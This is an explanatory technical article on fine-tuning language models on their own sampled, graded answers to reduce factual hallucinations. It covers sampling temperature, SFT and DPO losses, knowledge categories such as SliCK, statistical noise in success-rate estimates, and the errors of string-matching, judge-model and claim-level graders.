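# Building Fine-Tuning Datasets from a Model's Own Sampled Answers to Improve Factuality

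## How can a model's own answers become training data?

A large language model answers factual questions from what its parameters retained of its training text, and some of those answers are false. In one family of methods for reducing these errors, researchers ask the model the same question many times, grade its answers, and use them to build a dataset for fine-tuning that same model. Depending on what they select for the dataset, the fine-tuned model gives more correct answers, says more often that it does not know, or both.

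The errors at issue are factual hallucinations, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, describe as "convincing but factually inaccurate claims". Researchers often study them through closed-book question answering, where the model receives only the question, without documents or search results, so a right answer has to come from its parameters. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions generated from the Wikidata database. One of them is "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is a district of Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda. The model they tested, Google's PaLM 2-S, sometimes answered Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital, depending on which worked examples came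 before the question in the prompt.

### Drawing many answers to one question

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so asking the same question again may give a different answer. A sampled answer is an answer generated this way.

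A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how much the draws vary. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$, the software samples from the model's unchanged probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest tokens, and higher ones make less likely tokens more common. Suppose each place name is a single token, and the model gives Punta Gorda a probability of 0.6, Belmopan 0.3 and Dangriga, another Belizean town, 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$, these probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Punta Gorda approaches 1. How often a model answers correctly therefore depends partly on the temperature.

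Sampling temperature varies between studies. Tian and colleagues used 1.0, and Gekhman and colleagues used 0.5. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common settings, with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) sampled part of its answer pool at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, to combine conservative answers with diverse ones.

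### The five steps

The procedure runs as follows, with invented counts for the Toledo District question.

1. Collect questions. Each usually comes with a reference answer, which a person, a dataset or a document supplies. Here it is Punta Gorda.
2. Sample *n* answers to each question. With *n* = 10, say the model returns Punta Gorda six times, Belmopan three times and Dangriga once.
3. Grade every answer. The grader may be a program that looks for the reference answer in the text, a second language model acting as judge, a fact-checking pipeline, or a measure of the model's own confidence. Six of the ten answers pass. That fraction, 0.6, estimates the question's success rate *p*, the probability that a sampled answer to it is correct.
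4. Apply a selection rule, which fixes the questions and answers that enter the dataset and the form they take there. Many rules set a cut-off on the success rate, the known threshold. A question that reaches it counts as known, and one that falls short counts as unknown.
5. Train the model on the result.

"Known" is shorthand for a particular model's record of correct answers. A different model might answer "Punta Gorda" in all ten samples or in none.

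This method is also used outside factuality work. Lambert calls it rejection sampling and describes it as generating several responses to each prompt, scoring them, and fine-tuning on the best. The scorer is normally a reward model, a network trained to predict which response people would prefer. Factuality work instead scores responses on whether they are judged to be true.

Step 4 leaves a great deal of freedom. The ten answers could become any of these:

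| Selection rule | What enters the dataset | Yield | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one correct answer | The question with "Punta Gorda" as target | 1 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Keep every correct answer | The question with each of the six correct answers as target | 6 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Set right against wrong | "Punta Gorda" marked chosen, a wrong town marked rejected | 24 | Preference optimisation |
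| Refuse below the threshold | The question with "I don't know" as target | 1 | Supervised fine-tuning |

A rule's yield is the number of training examples it produces. The yield of 24 comes from pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones. When answers are this short, the six correct targets are identical, so keeping them all gives the question six times the weight. If the answers were full sentences, the targets would be six different wordings of one fact.

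The threshold determines whether the refusal rule applies. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) by default counts a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are correct. Under that rule, the Toledo question is unknown, and the model learns to decline it. With a threshold of 0.5, the same ten answers teach the model to reply "Punta Gorda". Which response is better to teach depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

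### What the two kinds of training do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given target response. For a question $x$ and a target $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ for the part of the target before token $t$, and $P_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to the next correct token. The loss is large where that probability is small. Lambert notes that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses the same formula on a large body of text. But fine-tuning leaves the question's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

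The loss summed over tokens is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer given the question, as in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025). If the model gives "Punta Gorda" a probability of 0.6, the loss on that target is about 0.5. If it gives a target a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, so unlikely targets produce the strongest corrections. The formula has no term for wrong answers, so Belmopan loses probability only because Punta Gorda gains it.

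Preference optimisation does use the wrong answers. Its unit is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The most common method in this literature is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

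where, for any response $y$,

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, normally from the end of supervised fine-tuning, and is unrelated to the reference answer. $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began, so it is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The loss multiplies the difference $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ by $\beta$, which sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. The function $\sigma$ then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over all pairs.

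At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of Punta Gorda from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers that of Belmopan from 0.3 to 0.1. The difference between the two values of $\Delta$ is then about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls only to 0.63, so further changes to the model can still reduce it substantially. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.22, which leaves much less to gain from further changes. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to where it began.

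Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When they removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and Lambert points out that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected one falling more. This matters for factual work because some of the lost probability may go to responses outside the dataset. In the running example, that could be a fourth town that nobody has graded.

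Rafailov and colleagues assume in their outline of the method that both responses come from the reference model. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy. Lambert explains that the term strictly covers only text from the model in its exact current state, but in preference tuning people also use it for text from the checkpoint where tuning started.

### Why use the model's own answers?

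The usual alternative is to train on answers written by people or other models. The choice makes little difference for the Toledo question, because the model's best answer is identical to the reference answer. It matters for another question from Gekhman and colleagues, "Where is Benedict located?" Their model gave answers such as Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the reference answer, Hubbard County. Fine-tuning on "Hubbard County" trains the model to state a specific fact that its parameters don't support. A common conjecture is that this teaches the model to give specific answers to other questions too, whether or not it has grounds for them.

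Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture, and their results largely supported it. Their model learned new facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many it learned. A dataset of the model's own correct answers avoids this problem because the model has already produced every target. However, such a dataset adds no facts, so it can only help the model use the facts it already has more reliably. It also includes lucky guesses without distinguishing them from well-founded answers.

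Tian and colleagues also argue that training a model to imitate text can favour a spread of guesses. They imagine a model that, when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?". This model is nearly always right, but its loss is enormous whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and many places, including Antarctica, will likely have a lower loss. Grading answers for truth provides a training signal that does not depend on matching one particular wording.

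Grading sampled answers automatically also removes most of the labour of human fact-checking, though the grader's mistakes may end up in the training data. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier finding that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography, and that annotating 505 of them cost about $2,000.

People who build these datasets may want the model to answer correctly more often, for example by getting the Toledo question right nine times in ten instead of six. To illustrate why this should be possible, Rafailov and colleagues note that a model ought to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its replies. The model already has the useful knowledge, and training has to select it. The other possible aim is to have the model refuse at the right times. Refusing here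 means giving a reply such as "I don't know" because it lacks the knowledge, not declining for safety reasons. That is the best reply this model can give to the Benedict question.

The aims can conflict, because a model that declines every question makes no false statements but is useless. Declining a question the model could have answered correctly is called over-refusal. Declining the Toledo question would prevent four wrong answers but also six right ones.

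### From predicting knowledge to training on it

The procedure grew out of research on whether models can tell what they know. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1, graded them, and turned the grades into labels. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones entered the training set 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know". They used these labels to train an added output that predicts whether the model will answer correctly, without aiming to change the answers themselves. Its predictions were well calibrated on trivia, meaning they matched how often the model was right, but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task.

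In 2023 Tian and colleagues trained a model on its own answers. They ranked sampled biographies and medical answers by the share of their claims judged correct, and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. Their 7-billion-parameter model had a factual error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues built a dataset that combined a model's correct answers with refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar method in a production system. Meta's developers followed the principle that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. They sampled the model's answers to questions about its own pretraining text and wrote refusals for the questions it consistently got wrong.

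*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) presents a training method that aims to make a model's answers consistent with its reports about its own knowledge. In one example, the model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal before training, but when "Do you know the answer?" preceded the same question, it answered that it did not. After training, it named lignite both times.

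## What do repeated answers reveal about what a model knows?

Nobody can observe a question's success rate directly. The fraction correct among $n$ sampled answers is only an estimate, much like a poll of $n$ voters. If the draws are independent and the true success rate is $p$, the typical gap between estimate and truth is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers a question correctly half the time ($p = 0.5$), the fraction of correct answers in a sample of $n = 10$ has a standard error of about 0.16. About one time in three, the ten answers will include at most three correct ones or at least seven. Quadrupling the number of answers only halves the standard error, so reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 answers per question.

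### From a noisy estimate to a label

Comparing this estimate with the known threshold gives the question a label, and a question near the threshold can get either label. The table gives the chance of each outcome when a model answers a question ten times.

| True success rate | All ten correct | At least five correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 62% | 0.1% |
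| 0.7 | 3% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 35% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 90% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The column for all ten correct corresponds to the default rule of Cheng and colleagues. A question that the model answers correctly at rate $p$ passes with probability $p^{10}$, which reaches 50% only when $p$ is about 0.93. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will fail the test about 65% of the time. When the target for unknown questions is a refusal, these failures teach the model to refuse questions it can usually answer. Even after a pass, the success rate remains uncertain. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, then after ten correct answers out of ten there is still about a 31% chance that the true rate is below 0.9.

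Averages over many questions vary much less by chance than the labels on single questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew eight answers to each question and found by resampling that chance moved the share of questions with a success rate above 0.5 by about half a percentage point either way. But a question whose true rate is 0.6 still has a 41% chance of getting a measured rate of 0.5 or lower from eight answers. Eight answers are therefore enough to compare models, but they leave many wrong labels in a training set if a lot of questions have true rates near 0.5.

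### SliCK: four categories from 170 answers

Gekhman and colleagues developed a finer measure, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), for their 2024 experiments on new knowledge.

1. Build ten prompts for the question. Each contains four randomly chosen worked examples of the same type, so a question about one person's job follows four questions about other people's jobs. PaLM 2-S was a base model, meaning that it had no training in following instructions, and the examples showed it the expected format.
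2. For each prompt, generate one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5. That makes 17 answers per prompt and 170 per question.
3. Compare every answer with the reference answer, and calculate the fraction correct separately for the ten greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones.
4. Assign the question to one of four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers correct | Sampled answers correct | Share of EntityQuestions | Example |
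|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All | Any number | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some | Any number | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None | None | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

These are the shares stated in the paper. Its table of training questions works out slightly differently, at 24, 25, 17 and 34%.

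The first three categories together count as known, which makes "known" a very generous label, since one correct answer among 160 samples is enough. For Scott McGrew's occupation, the greedy answers included film director and actor, but the question still counts as known because the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the samples. If the samples were independent, a question with a success rate of just 1% would meet this standard about 80% of the time, but it would almost never pass the test of ten correct answers out of ten. A statement that a model "knows" 64% of a dataset therefore means little without the rule used to define "known".

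Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses. By the paper's counts, 5% of questions asking which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where a person was born. Models may well have seen more text about countries, but countries are also easier to guess because there are far fewer of them than birthplaces.

The Unknown label was reliable. After fine-tuning on various datasets, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute, in which the model estimates the probability that the reference answer is true, and the question is labeled unknown if that probability is low. When both methods labeled a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer considerably more of the questions labeled by the second method.

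The ten prompts matter more than the total of 170 suggests. Sixteen answers to one prompt share the same four examples, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in correctness lies between prompts, the 160 sampled answers carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{160}{1 + 15\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is only 19. Adding prompts would increase it, but drawing more answers from the same prompt would barely help. Consistent with this, when Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, more of the questions labelled Unknown proved answerable after fine-tuning.

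### What moves the estimate?

The effect of temperature differs from question to question. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically sampled 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero the model always gives the same answer, so its success rate on a question is either 0 or 1. As the temperature rose, the success rate on nearly all questions followed one of two curves. It fell from 1 if the temperature-zero answer was right, and rose from 0 to a peak before falling if that answer was wrong. The tasks were coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, so the curves for factual recall may look different above zero.

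In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared sampled answers with greedy ones on about 1,700 factual questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A randomly drawn answer was correct 13.3% of the time, and the greedy answer 21.2%. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 11.3% and 22.7%. A dataset builder who counts a question as known only if nearly all answers are correct will therefore tend to find fewer known questions at temperature 1 than at a low temperature. If one correct answer is enough, a higher temperature can instead increase the number of known questions, because the model is more likely to produce alternatives when its most likely answer is wrong.

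Recent models may be less sensitive to temperature. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the rate of complete recall by at most 0.46 percentage points for four models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. That rate is an average, so some questions may still have switched from right to wrong while others switched from wrong to right. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that some models' accuracy collapses somewhere between 1.0 and 1.3.

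Answers from greedy decoding can also change over time. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested how models handle questions that a supplied text only partly covers, and found that answers at temperature 0 agreed within a day but not between days. In one case, nine of ten runs produced the same verdicts, but all three runs six days later gave the opposite answer. Some researchers combine greedy and sampled answers. *LUMOS* (2026) describes an accuracy measure for multiple-choice questions that gives equal weight to one greedy answer and ten answers at temperature 1.

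The worked examples in the prompt matter as well, as the Toledo District question showed. Rewording the question seems to matter less, at least on average. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests across 13 models and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Their tests compared overall results, so the answer to a particular question could still depend on its wording. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) guard against this by asking five different questions about each claim and sampling two answers to each.

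The choice of model version may also affect the results. Gekhman and colleagues tested a base model in 2024, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already been trained as an assistant. The two teams also used different questions and rules, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of assistant training. It is safest to measure the exact version that will be fine-tuned, with the kind of prompt its users will write.

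### Spending samples where they matter

Drawing the same number of answers to every question is wasteful. Under the rule that all ten must be correct, the first wrong answer settles the matter and sampling can stop there. The label comes out exactly as it would have with ten answers. The average number needed is

$$\frac{1 - p^{10}}{1 - p}$$

which is about 2 for a success rate of 0.5 and 6.5 for 0.9.

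Adaptive sampling means deciding during sampling whether to draw more answers. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a search problem. The method first draws three answers and scores them with a reward model. It uses the scores to estimate the average quality of the model's answers and how much that quality varies. It then draws another answer only if the expected improvement over the best one so far exceeds a set threshold, and it updates its estimates after each draw.

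On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 55.2% right when the best-scoring of 32 answers was used. With BEACON it got 54.0% right from an average of 6.5 answers, about 80% fewer. The weaker LLaMA-3.2-3B needed 15.8 answers on average because its scores varied more. Wan and colleagues also used the method to collect preference pairs for seven rounds of DPO, and reached accuracy comparable to using a fixed 16 answers per prompt.

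The goal there is to find one good answer, not to estimate a success rate. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the search can end at the first correct answer because no better score is possible. A question with a success rate of 0.3 may then look the same as one with 0.9. When the goal is to label questions, the stopping rule should depend on how certain the label is. Suppose a question counts as known when its success rate is above 0.5, and all success rates are again treated as equally likely at the start. After four correct answers in a row, the probability that the question is above the threshold is 97%. After two right and two wrong, it is 50%, so the next samples should go to that question. Wan and colleagues mention a variant of their method that uses similar right-or-wrong scoring, but their main experiments covered mathematics and general instructions, and the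 savings may not carry over to labelling facts.

Stopping early also leaves fewer answers to train on. Someone who wants several correct answers per question, or many preference pairs, may have to keep sampling after the label is settled.

### Consistency and correctness

Some adaptive methods stop sampling once a model's answers agree, on the assumption that agreement suggests the model knows the answer. Wan and colleagues object that wrong answers can also agree.

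*Inside-Out* gives the example question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. A set of ten samples will typically contain seven or eight BMWs, and about nine in ten such sets will contain no Volvo at all. Judged by agreement alone, the model appears fairly sure. Only checking the answers against a reference shows that its success rate is close to zero.

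This is not an isolated case. Across the three models in that study, the most common of 1,000 answers was correct for just 22.0% of the questions, barely more than the 21.2% for greedy decoding. Agreement can still be informative, because a model whose answers scatter widely can't be right most of the time. But high agreement doesn't distinguish a well-learned fact from a well-learned mistake.

A low success rate is also ambiguous, because a model may know an answer that it rarely or never produces. In *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. The paper then added the reference answer to the list of candidates and scored every candidate with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether an answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, even though the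 model had never produced it. One of these was the Volvo question, where the samples included "Volvo" but not the exact reference answer, "Volvo Buses".

They call this hidden knowledge. The evidence is stronger for some questions than for others, since coming first means less when the samples contain only a few different wrong answers, as they did for the bus. Still, it suggests that sampling measures what a model is likely to say, which can be less than what its parameters hold. More sampling doesn't remove this difference. If 1,000 draws produce no correct answer, the success rate is very probably below 0.3%, which is effectively zero for building a dataset.

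### Does "unknown" mean the fact is missing?

Calderon and colleagues approached the same problem without looking inside the models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether a model had stored each one, which they call encoding, and whether it knew the fact. To test encoding, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as encoded if more than half the gradable answers were correct on at least one of these tasks. To count as known, it had to pass the same cut-off on four questions asked without the passage. Two followed the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

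They ran the four questions with and without thinking, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The table shows the results without thinking. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of facts counted as not known that the model had still encoded.

| Model | Facts encoded | Facts known | Unknown facts that were encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 93% |
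| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 88% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 36% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 14% |

For the smallest model, "unknown" nearly always means that the fact is missing, while for the largest ones it nearly always means that the model has stored the fact but failed to recall it. Gemini-3-Pro's failures on rare facts were also mostly failures of recall. It had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

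In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not encoded. Gemma3 models had no such training. When prompted to reason step by step, they were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Prompting such a model to reason would therefore increase the number of questions counted as known if the rule requires only one correct answer, and reduce it if the rule requires nearly all answers to be correct.

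These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dataset. A fact fails the test if the model misses any one of the four questions, and reverse questions are harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions ran in the original direction and 74% in reverse. SliCK uses questions in one direction only. The encoding test is also fairly easy to pass, because completing a familiar passage is less demanding than answering a question, and the passage's roughly 100 words may help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.99.

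Even so, the result shows that "unknown" means only that the model didn't give the right answer often enough with a particular prompt, temperature and thinking setting. That may be all the label needs to record if the aim is to have the model refuse instead of answering wrongly, because a user who asks in the same way gets a false answer whether or not the model has stored the fact. If the aim is more correct answers, treating these questions as unanswerable gives up facts that the model could supply. One option is to sample with thinking on and use the correct answers as training targets for direct replies. Calderon and colleagues did not train any models, so their results can't show whether this would work.

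## How are sampled answers graded, and what do grading errors do?

A model's measured success rate depends partly on the grader. A grader understates the model's knowledge when it rejects correct answers, and lets false statements into the training data when it accepts wrong ones. Common graders differ in which error they make more often.

### String matching

The simplest grader is a program that compares the text of the answer with the reference answer. *Return of EM* (2024) distinguishes hard exact match, where the two must be identical, from soft exact match, where the answer only has to contain the reference. If the reference is "Punta Gorda", the answer "The capital is Punta Gorda" passes only under soft exact match.

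Cheng and colleagues used soft matching to build their dataset of answers and refusals. They justified the choice with an earlier paper, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, in which Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked the answers of five question-answering systems by hand. String matching agreed with people about 90% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

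Most of the disagreements were right answers that string matching rejected. On Natural Questions, annotators judged 78.8% of ChatGPT-4's answers right, while string matching accepted 61.8%. The two methods agreed on 82.5% of the answers. Together, these figures imply that string matching rejected about 22% of the right answers and accepted only about 1% of the wrong ones. It can reject a right answer that gives a name in a different form. For example, "Leo Messi" and "Lionel Andrés Messi" are both correct, but neither contains the string "Lionel Messi".

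Soft matching can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference answer is "Punta Gorda", it would accept "The capital is Belmopan, not Punta Gorda", because the reference answer appears in the text.

These errors cluster by question. If the only reference is "Lionel Messi" and the model always answers "Leo Messi", all ten samples fail and the question counts as unknown. A refusal dataset then teaches the model to decline a question it gets right every time. *Return of EM* reduces this problem by adding other acceptable forms of each answer before matching. That doesn't help when the reference is false, and Wang and colleagues found factual errors in some references.

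### Judge models

A judge model takes the question, the reference answer and the sampled answer, and labels the sampled answer correct or incorrect. In 2023 this was not clearly better than string matching. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with human annotators on 93.6% of one system's short answers to Natural Questions, but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long answers. String matching agreed with the annotators on 82.3% of those long answers. A second person agreed with the annotators at least 95% of the time.

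Newer judges agree much more closely with human graders on short answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares Gemini-2.5-Flash with two people on 400 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.93 for every pair of graders. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a human check upheld 97 of 100 grades on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions.

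An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports both kinds of error for legal questions. The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It accepted 85% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones, so it was mostly too strict. For example, it could reject an answer that was consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

Without a reference answer, a judge relies on its own knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on references are limited by the gaps in them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of imperfect graders, mostly in mathematics and coding, and found that model judges generally lean towards accepting answers. In one mathematics test, a judge model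 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. There are exceptions, such as another model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

Two judges can also disagree widely. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used a second judge to regrade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and up to a third of the labels changed.

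### Checking long text claim by claim

FActScore, a 2023 method, grades each claim in a text separately. A biography may contain twenty true claims and five false ones, so a single grade for the whole text is of little use.

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact.
2. A search system retrieves passages about the subject, usually from Wikipedia.
3. A second model decides whether the passages support each claim.

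The score is the share of claims that are supported, which is 0.8 for this biography. Tian and colleagues graded their training samples this way, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking to verify them.

Later methods changed the extraction step. According to Amatya and colleagues, FActScore's extraction suits only biographies. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses neighbouring sentences to identify what each claim refers to. Becker and colleagues chose VeriScore's extraction for general instructions because FActScore's often produced uncheckable claims, such as ones with an unexplained "he" or comments about the response itself.

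Every grading step can introduce errors. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Retrieval matters even more, because a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. Rechecking biographical claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points. VeriScore also gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question.

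To test VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the researchers agreed with each other on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A dataset builder can therefore be fairly confident in the claims VeriScore accepts, but deleting every claim it rejects will also remove many true ones.

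Verification seems to be easier when the grader has the right document. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a checker that compared each claim with its cited page matched the human verdict in 98 of 100 cases and was too generous in the other two. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.71 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 with the newer Qwen3.6-27B. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class of claim, so guessing between two classes scores 0.5. The two tests used different claims, so having the right document may explain only part of the gap.

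For some claims, experts disagree about the right label. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judging claims about the news had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council lacks legitimacy, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires.

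Claim-by-claim checking is also resource-intensive, because it may need several model calls and searches per claim. *EAVer* (2026) describes a system that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and stores the evidence for reuse.

### Grading by the model's own agreement

Tian and colleagues also developed a grader that needs no reference text. It uses the model's confidence in place of evidence.

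1. GPT-3.5 extracts the atomic claims from a response and turns each into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
2. The model, Llama-1-7B in their experiments, answers each question 20 times.
3. A program groups equivalent answers, either by comparing their words without common ones such as "the" or by asking GPT-3.5 whether they mean the same thing.
4. The shares of the groups determine the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the score of the response.

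An ambiguous question in the first step can make the model appear uncertain about a fact it has learned. For example, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might produce "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half.

If the groups have shares $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the score they call expected confidence is

$$\text{EC} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

Suppose the model gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1955 with probability 0.7 and as 1953 with probability 0.3. If those probabilities are also the chances that each year is right, the model writes 1955 and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and writes 1953 and is right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The score is the sum, 0.58. Maximum confidence, an alternative score, is the largest probability alone, 0.7, which suits a model that always gives its most probable answer.

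Neither score depends on which year the biography states, so a biography with 1953 gets the same 0.58 as one with 1955. The method therefore favours responses that stick to subjects the model answers consistently, and it can't separate right from wrong answers to a single question. In the Toledo District example, both "Punta Gorda" and "Belmopan" would score 0.46. To grade individual short answers, the method would have to use each answer's own share.

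The calculation also assumes that the model is well calibrated. Even if 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true, calibration doesn't identify which 30% are false. The wrong answer "BMW" for the Volvo B58 bus has a probability of 0.76 and alone contributes 0.58 to the score, so the grader would rate that claim at least as favourably as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year.

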